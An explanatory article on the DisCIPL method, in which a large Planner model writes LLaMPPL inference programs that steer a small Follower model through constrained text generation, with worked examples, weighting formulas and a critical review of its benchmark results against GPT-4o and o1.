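# Self-Steering Language Models: Gabriel Grand's DisCIPL method

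## Ways for a language model to spend computation on an answer

DisCIPL ("Distributional Constraints by Inference Programming with Language Models") is a method for making language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, produce text that obeys exact rules. One model, the Planner, reads the task and writes a short computer program. Many copies of a much smaller model, the Follower, then generate text as the program directs. Gabriel Grand, Joshua Tenenbaum, Vikash Mansinghka and Jacob Andreas of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Alexander Lew of MIT and Yale, introduced the method in *Self-Steering Language Models* (2025). The paper is part of research on test-time computation, which studies how much computing a trained model should do before answering a question, and in what form.

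### A sentence with "Glasgow" in fourth place

The paper's running example is a request for a sentence of exactly 18 words whose 4th, 8th and 11th words are "Glasgow", "in" and "and". The request comes from COLLIE, a benchmark of writing tasks with exact rules on characters, words and sentences. With a little patience, most fluent English speakers can write such a sentence, such as "The trains from Glasgow were running late in heavy snow and nobody at the station knew quite why." Grand and colleagues report that even very capable models had difficulty with these requests.

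The trouble starts with the way a model produces text. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token; the software draws one, appends it and repeats until it draws a marker for the end of the text. The probability of a whole text x is therefore a product of next-token probabilities:

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · …

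A language model can be treated as a probability distribution p over complete texts. A strict rule permits only some of those texts. Ideally, outputs would follow p restricted to the permitted texts, g(x) = p(x)/Z, where Z is the total probability that the model gives to them. The obvious way to sample from g is to generate whole texts and discard those that break the rule. Loula, LeBrun and colleagues (2025) point out in *Syntactic and Semantic Control of Large Language Models via Sequential Monte Carlo* that this takes 1/Z attempts on average for each success, or a million attempts if one generated text in a million passes.

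Generating left to right without waste would require a different calculation at each token:

p(next token | text so far, rule) ∝ p(next token | text so far) × P(the finished text will obey the rule | text so far, next token)

The model supplies the first factor directly. The second is a sum over every way the text might continue, which nobody can compute exactly in general. "The year begins" and "The students at" can both open an English sentence, but only the second can take "Glasgow" as the next word. Stating the rule in the prompt helps because a trained model shifts its probabilities towards text that follows instructions. However, this shift is a learned approximation to the second factor, and it can be poor for word positions and character counts.

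Blocking every token that would immediately break a rule takes little computation, but it can leave a model partway through a word that it can't finish without breaking the rule. Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*. They gave a model the opening "The Fed says" and forbade words of more than five letters. The model began words with the tokens "infl" and "mortg", which were within the limit, but couldn't complete "inflation" or "mortgage" without exceeding it.

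### Reasoning, sampling and search

OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 use extra computation to write a long chain of thought before answering, in which they can try out wordings, count words and correct themselves. This approach is flexible because the model can structure its work differently for each problem, and nobody has to supply a scoring rule or search procedure in advance. That makes it hard to beat on requests that no engineer foresaw, and o1 was the strongest system in the paper's tests.

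The drawback of long reasoning is that each token depends on the ones before it, so ten thousand tokens take ten thousand sequential steps, however many processors are free. Grand and colleagues add that if a model writes out a tree of alternatives as one long text, the text grows exponentially with the depth of the tree. An exhaustive search with three options at each of ten steps would cover 59,049 paths, though a model that drops bad branches early writes far less. Long reasoning also does not guarantee a correct result. Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, recalls that o1 matched the top 0.1 percent of American high school students on a hard mathematics contest but could not play tic-tac-toe successfully.

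Another approach is to make many short attempts. In best-of-N sampling, the model writes N independent answers and a scoring rule picks one. Majority voting instead picks the most frequent answer. Because the attempts are independent, they can all run at once. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) gives strong evidence for this approach. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of real software bugs to fix, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of problems with one attempt and 56% with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43%. Such gains carry over directly to tasks like coding and formal proof, where a computer can check each answer.

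Repeated sampling helps little when the model rarely succeeds. If a model solves a given problem with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. With 250 attempts, that chance is about 92% if p is one in a hundred, but 0.025% if p is one in a million. Sampling amplifies an ability the model already has, and a small model has almost no ability to write the Glasgow sentence. Voting doesn't help either, because two independent attempts at a sentence will hardly ever match word for word. Sampling also wastes computation even when it works, because a model that gets the fourth word wrong still writes the remaining fourteen.

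Search by an outside algorithm avoids that waste by evaluating partial solutions. The best-known example is *Tree of Thoughts* (2023), by Shunyu Yao and colleagues. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) divides such a system into a generator that proposes several next steps, an evaluator that rates each partial solution, and a standard search algorithm that chooses where to continue. In the Game of 24, for example, the player must combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, the model proposes a few first operations and labels each resulting position "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The algorithm drops the impossible positions and expands the rest until it reaches a solution such as (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). According to *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), a review of such techniques, Tree of Thoughts beat chain-of-thought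 prompting and majority voting on all three tasks that Yao and colleagues tried, but it required a lot of computation.

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) scores many unfinished texts as they are generated, dropping weak candidates and copying strong ones. In three of the four domains that Loula and colleagues tested, SMC did at least as well as a version without the dropping and copying while using a tenth as many candidates. To set up a search, somebody has to decide what counts as a step, how to score a partial answer and when to discard it, and a scorer for the Game of 24 is useless for a travel itinerary. The model must also be reasonably likely to produce good steps, since a search algorithm can only select from the candidates it has.

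### Letting the model write the search

Grand and colleagues start from the observation that a model may fail to carry out the steps of a solution and still be good at describing the problem's structure, including how to verify an answer and how to search for one. *New method enables small language models to solve complex reasoning tasks*, an article from their own laboratory, MIT CSAIL, gives the example of Sudoku, which a language model solves badly or inefficiently even though it can check a completed grid.

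In the Glasgow example, a few lines of Python can verify the sentence by splitting the text at the spaces, counting the pieces and comparing three of them with the required words. A search plan is nearly as easy to state: write up to the fourth word, put "Glasgow" there, continue to the eighth, and so on. A model that cannot reliably count to 18 while composing can still write "18" in a program, and the computer will then count without error. Even a small model can try to supply words that read well between the fixed ones, and many copies can try in parallel.

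"Self-Steering Language Models" proposes that a language model, called the Planner, write a new search procedure for each task. This would keep the flexibility of written reasoning, because the Planner can respond to any request, and add the parallelism and early pruning of an outside algorithm. Andreas compares the method with earlier work that used language models to turn problems in mathematics and robotics into code. He told MIT CSAIL that "we can now use LMs to auto-formalize text generation itself".

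The argument is persuasive for rules that code can express, where the gap between stating a rule and following it is widest. It is weaker elsewhere, since no short program can check whether a grant abstract is convincing, and the answers to many mathematical problems are hard to check. The proposal also shifts the risk of error to the program rather than removing it. A mistake in one program affects every candidate text produced under it, whereas mistakes in independent samples differ from one another. Experiments are needed to show whether the Planner writes correct programs often enough.

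### Earlier work, 2023 to 2025

The idea grew out of three papers that Grand co-wrote, each of which left a different part of the job to people. *From Word Models to World Models* (Wong, Grand and colleagues, 2023) used a language model to translate and left the reasoning to other software. Its introductory example is a tug-of-war tournament. A program in Church, a programming language for probability models, gives each player a tendency to slack off and a strength drawn from a bell curve with mean 50 and standard deviation 20. OpenAI's Codex model translated English sentences about match results into Church statements, and questions into queries. The Church software then simulated 1,000 tournaments consistent with the statements and answered the queries with probabilities. Given Josh's earlier victories, for example, it calculated a 23.9% chance that a newcomer called Gabe would beat him.

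The division of labour is already close to that of DisCIPL, with a language model writing code and a separate engine doing the inference. But Wong and colleagues wrote the tournament model and the prompt's sample translations themselves, and the user had to mark each sentence as a fact or a question. They also explored how language could build new world models, but they offered their examples as illustrations and claimed no benchmark result. Three years later, Tenenbaum acknowledged that human scientists had written at least part of the code in every domain where this research had produced highly predictive models of human reasoning.

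Lew and colleagues applied the same methods to text generation. They treated a rule as evidence and the permitted texts as the distribution to infer. They approximated this distribution with SMC, using about as much computation as beam search, a standard method that keeps the most probable partial texts. They also explained why looking for the single most probable text is the wrong aim. With a large beam, beam search completed "The Fed says" with the word "no". That completion has a probability of about eight in a million, which is still higher than that of any single long sentence, because long sentences divide their probability among an enormous number of variants.

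The paper came with LLaMPPL, a Python library for writing such tasks as short programs. Its evidence was small demonstrations, and the user had to write each program, specifying what one step adds to the text, which conditions must hold and how to score the result. These choices affected the quality of the output. For a task that required a completion to suit two prompts at once, Lew and colleagues wrote two programs with the same mathematical target. The program that used both prompts when proposing each word gave better results than the one that used only the first.

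Loula and colleagues later ran larger tests, which they presented at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR). They ran SMC with ten candidates in four domains, using an open model with 8 billion parameters for three domains and one with 70 billion for the fourth, data science. The scores below are accuracies, except for molecules, where the score measures how closely a compound resembles a drug.

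| Domain | Grammar | Additional check on unfinished output | Model alone | With SMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inferring a planner's goal | Syntax of the planning language | Simulate a plan and compare the outcome with the goal | 0.063 | 0.419 |
| Python for data science | None | Run the partial program on a test case | 0.213 | 0.407 |
| Database queries (SQL) | SQL syntax | Confirm that columns belong to the queried tables | 0.531 | 0.620 |
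| Molecule design | Syntax of a chemical notation | Validate the partial molecule | 0.132 | 0.577 |

In three of the domains, the smaller models outperformed models more than eight times their size. But people had chosen or written every grammar and check in the table, and much of the improvement came from these. When Loula and colleagues compared versions of the system with and without each component, the additional checks brought large gains in three domains even without SMC's corrections to the weights. This human work was laborious but among the most valuable parts of the system, which is a good reason to try to automate it. DisCIPL assigns it to the Planner, although Grand and colleagues still wrote a set of example programs for the Planner's prompt.

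Grand and his co-authors released *Self-Steering Language Models* as a preprint on 9 April 2025. It was an oral presentation that spring at VerifAI, an ICLR workshop on AI verification. The researchers released a revised version on 8 August and presented the work at the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM) in October.

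## How the Planner's program directs the Followers

A DisCIPL run begins with a call to the Planner, which was GPT-4o in the main experiments. The prompt contains the user's task, a LLaMPPL tutorial written like a README file, and a set of example programs. The Planner replies with a Python class and does no reasoning outside that code. DisCIPL then runs N copies of the program, and the Follower, Llama-3.2-1B, generates the text. Each copy, called a particle, holds one unfinished text, a weight, and any variables the program needs to track its progress, such as the current word count.

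If the program crashes or runs out of time, the software sends the traceback, Python's record of where the error occurred, to the Planner, which writes a corrected version. The Planner has up to three tries. The time limit is two minutes for a sentence, four for a paragraph and six for the PUZZLES tasks, and a run also stops after 1,000 steps. Because the Planner never receives the generated texts, it cannot correct a program that runs to the end but applies the wrong rule. When a task is repeated, the code that Grand and colleagues released reuses the stored program by default, so only the Follower has to run again.

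### What the Planner writes

The main part of the program is a method called step(), which extends the text by one unit. The Planner chooses the unit, which can be anything from a token to a whole sentence. The software calls step() on every particle repeatedly until all the texts are complete. Another method, check(), tests a finished text and returns true or false. A simplified program for the Glasgow sentence could look like this:

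```python
class GlasgowSentence(BaseModel):
    fixed = {4: "Glasgow", 8: "in", 11: "and"}
    length = 18
    position = 1                      # number of the next word

    @classmethod
    def prior_prompt(cls):
        return "Write one clear, natural sentence."

    async def step(self):
        await self.hint(f"Next comes word {self.position} of 18.")
        while self.position <= self.length:
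            n = self.position
            self.position += 1
            if n in self.fixed:
                await self.extend_with(self.fixed[n])
                return                # this step is complete
            await self.next_word()
        async with PunctuationMask(self):
            await self.next_token()
        await self.end()

    async def check(self, text):
        words = text.rstrip(".!?").split()
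        return len(words) == self.length and all(
            words[n - 1] == w for n, w in self.fixed.items())
```

The first three calls to step() each add words up to and including the next fixed word, which is "Glasgow", then "in", then "and". The fourth call adds the remaining seven words and ends the sentence. The Follower chooses every free word through next_word().

Although step() builds the sentence to the required pattern, check() can catch errors that step() misses. The tutorial compares check() to a unit test, a small test programmers write to confirm that their code works. For example, two calls to next_word() can produce "well-known", which step() counts as two words. check() counts it as one, so it would reject the sentence.

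### Sampling, forcing and forbidding text

The program controls the Follower through a few basic operations, described in the MIT Probabilistic Computing Project's (probcomp) documentation for LLaMPPL. The simplest is sample(), which draws a value from a probability distribution, such as the Follower's distribution over the next token. The condition() operation requires a statement to be true, and if it is false, the particle's weight drops to zero and the particle stops.

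With observe(), the program requires a distribution to produce a particular value. This sets the same constraint as drawing a value and then calling condition() to reject any other, but it can be far more efficient. Suppose the Follower gives "Glasgow" a probability of 1% after "The students at". Drawing and then conditioning would eliminate about 99 particles in 100. Calling observe() instead puts "Glasgow" into every particle and multiplies each weight by 0.01, so all the particles survive and their weights reflect how unlikely the word was.

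Rules often apply to a set of tokens rather than a single one, and LLaMPPL handles these with masks. In probcomp's *hfppl* documentation, which uses the library's former name, a mask is a set of tokens that defines a yes-or-no draw. The probability of "yes" is the probability that the next token is in the set. Observing "yes" restricts the next token to the set, which is how the program above forces a closing punctuation mark. A program can also sample the answer and act on it. For example, if sentences must have 12 to 20 words, then after each word from the twelfth onwards, the program can sample whether the next token is punctuation and end the sentence if it is.

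Masks can also enforce exact lengths. When a COLLIE task requires a sentence of exactly 82 characters, the expert program, which Grand and his co-authors wrote by hand, excludes every token longer than the remaining space. It also excludes the end marker until the text reaches 82 characters.

Ordinary Python code can do the rest of the work. One PUZZLES task is to list at most seven ingredients for brownies, costing less than $18 in total. In the expert program, the Follower writes one line, and the code extracts the price and adds it to a running total. If the total exceeds $18, a call to condition() eliminates the particle. Before each line, the program also calls hint(), which adds a short note with the remaining budget to the Follower's instructions so that the Follower doesn't have to do the subtraction.

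### Two prompts and one target

The Follower uses two prompts. It generates text from the proposal prompt, which contains the user's task and the latest hint. It scores that text using the prior prompt, a more general request, such as one for a grammatical and sensible sentence. The Planner writes the prior prompt as part of the program. Every new token enters both contexts, so they always contain the same unfinished text.

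If the Follower scored text under the task prompt, an awkward sentence might score well because the instructions made the required words more likely. A prior with no information about "Glasgow" gives the word a high probability only where it fits the preceding text. The proposal helps the Follower choose words that lead up to "Glasgow", such as "at" or "from" as the third word.

In the formulas below, p stands for probabilities under the prior and q for probabilities under the proposal. The program's target is again the model's distribution restricted to the permitted texts, with the prior prompt supplying p:

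g(x) = p(x) · 1[x obeys the program's rules] / Z

The term 1[…] is 1 for a permitted text and 0 for any other, so permitted texts should appear in proportion to their probability as ordinary writing. By default, the software computes both p and q at a temperature of 0.7, which shifts probability towards the more likely tokens.

The proposal does not appear in the formula, so a better hint changes how quickly the search finds good texts but not the target.

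### How each token changes a weight

The proposal generates texts with the wrong frequencies, and the weights correct for this. If the program produces a permitted text x with probability r(x) and gives it the weight p(x)/r(x), the text's average contribution is r(x) · p(x)/r(x) = p(x), which is its target probability before division by Z.

The same correction applies at each new token, which multiplies the weight by its prior probability divided by the probability with which the program produced it. In the table, p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities of a single token x given the text so far, A is a set of allowed tokens, and q(A) is the total probability the proposal assigns to A.

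| How the program adds token x | Probability of producing x | Factor for the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Samples it freely | q(x) | p(x) / q(x) |
| Forces it | 1 | p(x) |
| Samples it from the allowed set A | q(x) / q(A) | p(x) · q(A) / q(x) |

The code in the paper's appendix gives the same results. For a free token, sample() draws from the proposal and multiplies the weight by p(x)/q(x). For a forced token, observe() adds the token to the proposal's context and multiplies the weight only by p(x). A word of several tokens contributes one such factor for each token.

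The code handles a mask in two operations. First, observe() multiplies the weight by p(A), the prior's total probability for the allowed tokens, then restricts both distributions to those tokens and rescales them. Next, sample() draws a token x and multiplies the weight by the ratio of its rescaled probabilities, p(x)/p(A) divided by q(x)/q(A). The two p(A) terms cancel, so the two operations together multiply the weight by p(x) · q(A)/q(x).

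For example, suppose the program requires closing punctuation and the Follower picks a full stop. Suppose also that the proposal gives closing marks a total probability of 0.20 and the full stop 0.15, while the prior gives them 0.15 and 0.12. The mask multiplies the weight by 0.15 and the draw multiplies it by 0.80/0.75, for a total factor of 0.16. The formula gives the same result: 0.12 × 0.20/0.15 = 0.16.

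These factors also penalize texts that satisfy a rule clumsily. The program for 82 characters forces the end marker after the 82nd character of every text, even in the middle of a phrase, and the weight is multiplied by the prior probability that the text ends there. That probability is tiny after "the cat sat on the" and much higher after a complete sentence with a full stop.

### Rejection sampling, importance sampling and SMC

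Grand and colleagues implemented three ways to use the inference budget. In rejection sampling (RS), the Follower writes each text in a single step, and the software keeps the texts that pass check(). RS requires the least from the Planner, because writing a test is easier than planning a search. But like any repeated sampling, it fails when the Follower rarely satisfies the rule by chance.

Importance sampling (IS) uses step() and the weights. All N particles run to the end independently, and the software then picks one finished text at random, with probability proportional to its weight. Every particle can satisfy the rules this way, but one with a hopeless opening still uses as much computation as the others. The differences between the weights also grow as the factors accumulate. If one text is a tenth as probable as another at each of four steps, it ends with a ten-thousandth of the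 other's weight. In a run with 32 particles, only one or two may then have a realistic chance of being picked.

SMC runs the same program but redistributes the particles along the way. After each step, the software divides the weights by their sum, so that they add up to 1, and computes the effective sample size:

ESS = 1 / (w₁² + w₂² + … + w_N²)

The effective sample size ranges from 1, when one particle has all the weight, to N, the number of particles, when all the weights are equal. When it falls below a threshold, N/2 by default, the software resamples. It draws N particles from the current ones, with replacement and with probabilities proportional to their weights, so a high-weight particle may appear several times in the new set and a low-weight one may not appear at all. Each copy then gets the average of the old weights, which preserves the total.

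Copies begin with identical text but soon diverge, because each draws its own next tokens. Resampling moves computation from poor openings to good ones. It also reduces variety, and after several rounds all the surviving texts may share one opening, so the software resamples only when the weights have become very uneven. SMC also loses some parallelism, because all particles must finish their current step before the software can compare them.

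### The Glasgow sentence with four particles

Suppose, for example, that N is 4 and the first call to step() has produced the four openings below. The numbers are invented. The free words contribute the factors for sampled tokens, and "Glasgow" contributes its prior probability because the program forces that word.

| Opening | Factor from the free words | Prior probability of "Glasgow" | Weight | Normalized weight |
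|---|---|---|---|---|
| The students at Glasgow | 0.7 | 0.0100 | 0.0070 | 0.70 |
| The trains from Glasgow | 0.5 | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 0.20 |
| My old friend Glasgow | 0.8 | 0.0010 | 0.0008 | 0.08 |
| The big brown Glasgow | 1.0 | 0.0002 | 0.0002 | 0.02 |

All four openings satisfy the rule about the fourth word. "The big brown" has the best score for its free words because it is a normal way to begin a sentence. But the next word would usually be a noun like "dog" or "bear", so the prior gives "Glasgow" a very low probability there.

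The squared normalized weights sum to 0.5368, giving an effective sample size of about 1.86. This is below the threshold of 2, so the software resamples. Four draws give an average of 2.8 copies of "The students at Glasgow" and 0.08 copies of "The big brown Glasgow". The first has about a 99% chance of surviving, and the second has about a 92% chance of disappearing.

Say the draws produce three copies of the students opening and one of the trains opening. Each gets the average weight, 0.0025. In the next step, the particles add three free words and then "in":

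- The students at Glasgow often eat lunch in
- The students at Glasgow have launched workshops in
- The students at Glasgow were quite tall in
- The trains from Glasgow run every hour in

The software weighs these four in turn, and the process repeats until the text reaches "and". In the last step, the particles add seven words and a punctuation mark. One result could be "The students at Glasgow often eat lunch in the library and leave their empty cups on the tables."

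The paper's appendix illustrates an actual run with 16 particles, in which "The students at Glasgow" likewise survived the first step and "The big brown Glasgow" did not.

### Why the size of a step matters

Resampling compares particles at the end of each step, which is fair only if they have made similar progress. Particles in the Glasgow program always meet this condition because they all stop at the same fixed word. Other COLLIE tasks require a sentence that includes "have", "rising" and "the" in any position. If each step adds one word, some particles will have placed a required word while others are still adding ordinary ones.

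Suppose two particles read "Smoke was", and one continues with "rising" and the other with "drifting". The proposal's prompt includes the task, so it might give "rising" a probability of 0.2, while the prior gives it only 0.002, which makes that particle's factor 0.01. If both prompts give "drifting" a probability of 0.03, its factor is 1. Resampling then favours the "drifting" particle by a hundred to one, although the "rising" particle has already met part of the request. The weights are correct for the target in the long run, since the weight of a sentence that never includes "rising" will eventually drop to zero, but by then there may be no particle left that includes it.

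The tutorial fixes this by making each step longer. Each call to step() adds words until one of the required words appears, so every particle has added one required word before the software compares them. But if one call writes the whole sentence, the software can't resample partway through, and SMC does no better than IS. The tutorial recommends that a step cover one coherent piece of text that satisfies a rule or makes definite progress. The expert programs use a token for character counts, a line for poems and ingredient lists, and a sentence for most paragraph tasks. GPT-4o tended to choose single words, even with an expert program in its prompt.

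LLaMPPL also offers twist() for this problem. As probcomp explains, a program can use it to raise a particle's weight temporarily and mark it as promising. The software removes the bonus before the next step, and the final target stays the same. This could protect the particle that has already used "rising", but the tutorial does not list twist() among the methods for the Planner.

### Guarantees and their limits

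As N grows, the weighted output of both IS and SMC converges to the program's target under technical conditions, mainly that the proposal can produce every text the target permits and that the weights do not vary too wildly. This does not guarantee that the output will be close to the target with any particular number of particles, such as the 32 that Grand and his co-authors used for sentences.

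Satisfying the rules can be easier than reaching convergence. If step() can produce only permitted texts, one particle is enough to satisfy the rules, and more particles improve only how well the text reads. If the program instead generates freely and uses condition() to eliminate failures, as the brownie program does with prices, it needs enough particles for at least one to survive.

None of this guarantees that the program expresses the user's request. If the Planner wrote 17 instead of 18 in the Glasgow program, adding particles would produce sentences that sound more natural but still have the wrong length. The Planner also writes check(), so it can repeat the same misreading there, and check() would then not catch the error.

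A requirement that code can't easily express can lose its effect if it appears only in the proposal prompt. Suppose a user asks for a cheerful sentence of 18 words, and the Planner writes a rule for the length and a prior prompt that mentions only grammar and sense. The proposal prompt still contains the word "cheerful", so the sentences will probably be cheerful when there are few particles. But as the number of particles N grows, dividing by q cancels the word's influence, and the output moves towards sentences of ordinary mood. To keep the sentences cheerful, the Planner has to include that requirement in the prior prompt or in a rule.

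## Accuracy and fluency against GPT-4o and o1

Grand and colleagues tested DisCIPL on COLLIE and on PUZZLES, a set of four longer writing tasks they devised. The figures below come from the April 2025 version of their paper and compare models released in 2024.

### The tests

COLLIE has 13 types of task, and the researchers used the nine that concern sentences or paragraphs, which supplied 562 requests. They left out the word-level types because rules about single letters are hard to enforce on models that work in tokens. COLLIE's creators had found that GPT-4 satisfied about half of all the benchmark's requests.

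PUZZLES has one prompt for each of its four tasks, so Grand and colleagues ran every method ten times on each prompt. Besides the brownie ingredients, the tasks are:

- a poem of eight lines with eight words each
- a grant abstract of 75 to 100 words about elephant conservation that avoids 17 obvious terms, such as "wildlife" and "habitat"
- a three-day itinerary for Singapore with at least four activities a day, times in a fixed format and nine hours free each day

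The inference budget N was 32 for sentences, 8 for paragraphs and 16 for PUZZLES. For each type of task, the Planner's prompt contained the expert programs for the other types in the same set, but not the one for the type being tested. For PUZZLES, it also contained the COLLIE programs. The Planner therefore had examples of techniques such as counting words, which it had to adapt to a new request.

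The researchers compared DisCIPL with Llama-3.2-1B alone, the same model with beam search, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and o1. They queried o1 only once per request because of its cost and because they expected it to score near the maximum. They limited GPT-4o's output to 32 tokens for a sentence, 128 for a paragraph and 512 for a PUZZLES task, but allowed o1 25,000 tokens for any request. GPT-4o therefore had too few tokens to draft a sentence, count its words and try again.

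The measure of accuracy is Pass@1, the probability that the one text a method returns satisfies all the rules. DisCIPL picks its answer by weight, so its score for a request is the share of the total weight that belongs to valid texts:

Pass@1 = (sum of the weights of valid texts) / (sum of all weights)

If four finished sentences have weights of 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1 and only the first two are valid, Pass@1 is 0.8. For the models without weights, every text counts equally, so drawing 32 sentences from GPT-4o instead of one makes the estimate of its accuracy more precise but doesn't raise the expected score.

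### Results by task

The table gives Pass@1 for each task. RS, IS and SMC are the three versions of DisCIPL.

| Task | Llama alone | RS | IS | SMC | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Sentences** | | | | | | |
| Exact number of characters | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.07 | 0.84 |
| Exact length, three words in fixed positions | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.98 |
| Minimum length, no long words | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.21 | 1.00 |
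| Three given words in any position | 0.27 | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| **Paragraphs** | | | | | | |
| Same first word in every sentence | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Exact number of sentences, some words banned | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Exact number of sentences, each within a length range | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Minimum number of long sentences | 0.24 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.83 | 0.74 | 1.00 |
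| Given last word for each sentence | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.51 | 0.83 |
| **PUZZLES** | | | | | | |
| Poem | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| Grant abstract | 0.07 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Ingredients list | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| Itinerary | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

With SMC, DisCIPL beat GPT-4o on eight tasks and lost on five. Its largest gains came on tasks that require counting or exact positions. On the Glasgow type of request, GPT-4o succeeded 3% of the time, while a one-billion-parameter model guided by the Planner's programs succeeded 81% of the time. GPT-4o was far better at including three given words anywhere in a sentence, which requires no counting.

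DisCIPL outscored o1 on only two tasks, and the evidence for both wins is weak. On exact character counts, IS beat o1 by about five sentences out of 38, and SMC tied with o1. On the ingredients list, SMC succeeded in about five runs out of ten, IS in seven and o1 in four. Ten runs of a single prompt are too few to establish a difference of that size.

MIT's publicity described the PUZZLES results more favourably. *Enabling small language models to solve complex reasoning tasks*, a December 2025 article from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, said that DisCIPL performed well against o1 on ingredients lists, itineraries and grant proposals, while GPT-4o "struggled with these requests". GPT-4o did fail on the ingredients list and the itinerary, but it wrote a valid grant abstract 98% of the time, compared with 20% for DisCIPL with SMC. Across the four PUZZLES tasks,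 DisCIPL with SMC averaged 0.42, GPT-4o 0.25 and o1 0.82.

A text can also satisfy the rules without being useful. Grand and colleagues printed one randomly chosen valid output for each PUZZLES task. The brownie ingredient list costs $13.25, under the $18 limit, but contains no flour. The grant abstract uses "habitats" twice although the prompt bans "habitat", so the official check evidently accepts the plural.

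### The published averages

In the paper's summary, DisCIPL with SMC scores 0.88 on paragraph tasks, against 0.87 for GPT-4o. That apparent tie depends on how the researchers averaged the five tasks. Their appendix describes a method that should weight every task type equally, but the published averages match a calculation that gives more weight to types with fewer requests.

The five paragraph types have 9, 94, 93, 18 and 89 requests. If each type's weight is proportional to one divided by its number of requests, the weights are about 0.558, 0.053, 0.054, 0.279 and 0.056. For SMC, this gives:

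0.558 × 1.00 + 0.053 × 0.78 + 0.054 × 0.65 + 0.279 × 0.83 + 0.056 × 0.20 ≈ 0.88

More than half of the score therefore comes from nine requests for paragraphs in which every sentence starts with the same word. That was the easiest paragraph task, and even Llama alone scored 0.88 on it. With equal weights, the averages are:

SMC: (1.00 + 0.78 + 0.65 + 0.83 + 0.20) / 5 ≈ 0.69

GPT-4o: (0.96 + 0.91 + 0.87 + 0.74 + 0.51) / 5 ≈ 0.80

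The same recalculation for the other methods gives the figures below.

| Method | Sentences, published | Sentences, equal weights | Paragraphs, published | Paragraphs, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama alone | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| DisCIPL, RS | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.61 |
| DisCIPL, IS | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| DisCIPL, SMC | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.84 | 0.72 |
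| GPT-4o | 0.24 | 0.32 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| o1 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

The researchers may have corrected the error later. An unsigned online summary of the conference version, *DisCIPL* (2025), gives sentence scores of 0.76 for DisCIPL, 0.07 for Llama alone and 0.96 for o1. These scores are the equal-weight averages.

After the correction, DisCIPL still scores more than twice as high as GPT-4o on sentences, but GPT-4o is now ahead on paragraphs, where the two had tied. DisCIPL closes about three-quarters of the gap between Llama and GPT-4o there, which is a large improvement for such a small model. If all 303 paragraph requests count equally instead, GPT-4o's lead grows, with a score of 0.77 against DisCIPL's 0.58.

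### The loss of fluency

To measure how well the texts read, Grand and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to analyse each one in up to three sentences and rate its coherency from 1 to 10. The ratings cover all texts, including those that broke the rules. The averages below give each task equal weight.

| Domain | Llama alone | RS | IS | SMC | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
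| Sentences | 8.4 | 8.4 | 5.1 | 5.6 | 9.1 | 8.8 | 7.7 |
| Paragraphs | 8.3 | 8.5 | 5.9 | 6.8 | 9.1 | 9.2 | 8.5 |
| PUZZLES | 9.1 | 8.9 | 5.7 | 6.4 | 8.9 | 9.4 | 9.0 |

The paper's own averages for sentences are similar, at 5.7 for SMC, 7.7 for o1 and 9.1 for GPT-4o. DisCIPL's score is lower partly because it follows the rules. A model that ignores an instruction to put "4" at the end of an 11-word sentence can write whatever sounds natural, and GPT-4o ignored or failed most such instructions. o1 is a fairer comparison because it also obeyed the rules, and its sentences still scored about two points higher than DisCIPL's.

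The gap was similar on Glasgow-type requests, where SMC scored 4.7 and o1 scored 6.5. This is hard to reconcile with MIT EECS's statement that DisCIPL handled such requests with accuracy and coherence similar to o1's. DisCIPL did better on some other tasks, such as poems, where it scored 8.8 with SMC and o1 scored 8.9.

The ratings are only a rough guide, because GPT-4o-mini hardly distinguished between models of very different ability. It gave Llama's unaided PUZZLES answers 9.1 and o1's 9.0. It also rated its own sentences slightly above GPT-4o's, which could reflect a bias toward its own style. Its prompt contained the text but not the original request, so it could not allow for awkward wording that the rules made hard to avoid. Grand and colleagues chose this method because it was cheap and easy to run at scale, and they did not collect human ratings. Small differences in the table mean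 little, but a gap of two or three points on sentences is probably real.

### Where the accuracy comes from

RS, IS and SMC use the same Follower and the same number of texts, so comparing them helps show which part of DisCIPL improves the scores. RS, which only checks finished texts, raised the average score on the sentence tasks from 0.07 for Llama alone to 0.20. IS, in which the Planner's code also controls the writing, raised it to 0.84. On three of the four sentence tasks, RS scored between 0.00 and 0.03 and IS between 0.86 and 0.97.

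Most of the gain on sentences therefore comes from building the rules into generation. Adding resampling, as SMC does, lowered the average from 0.84 to 0.76. On paragraphs and PUZZLES, SMC was only slightly more accurate than IS.

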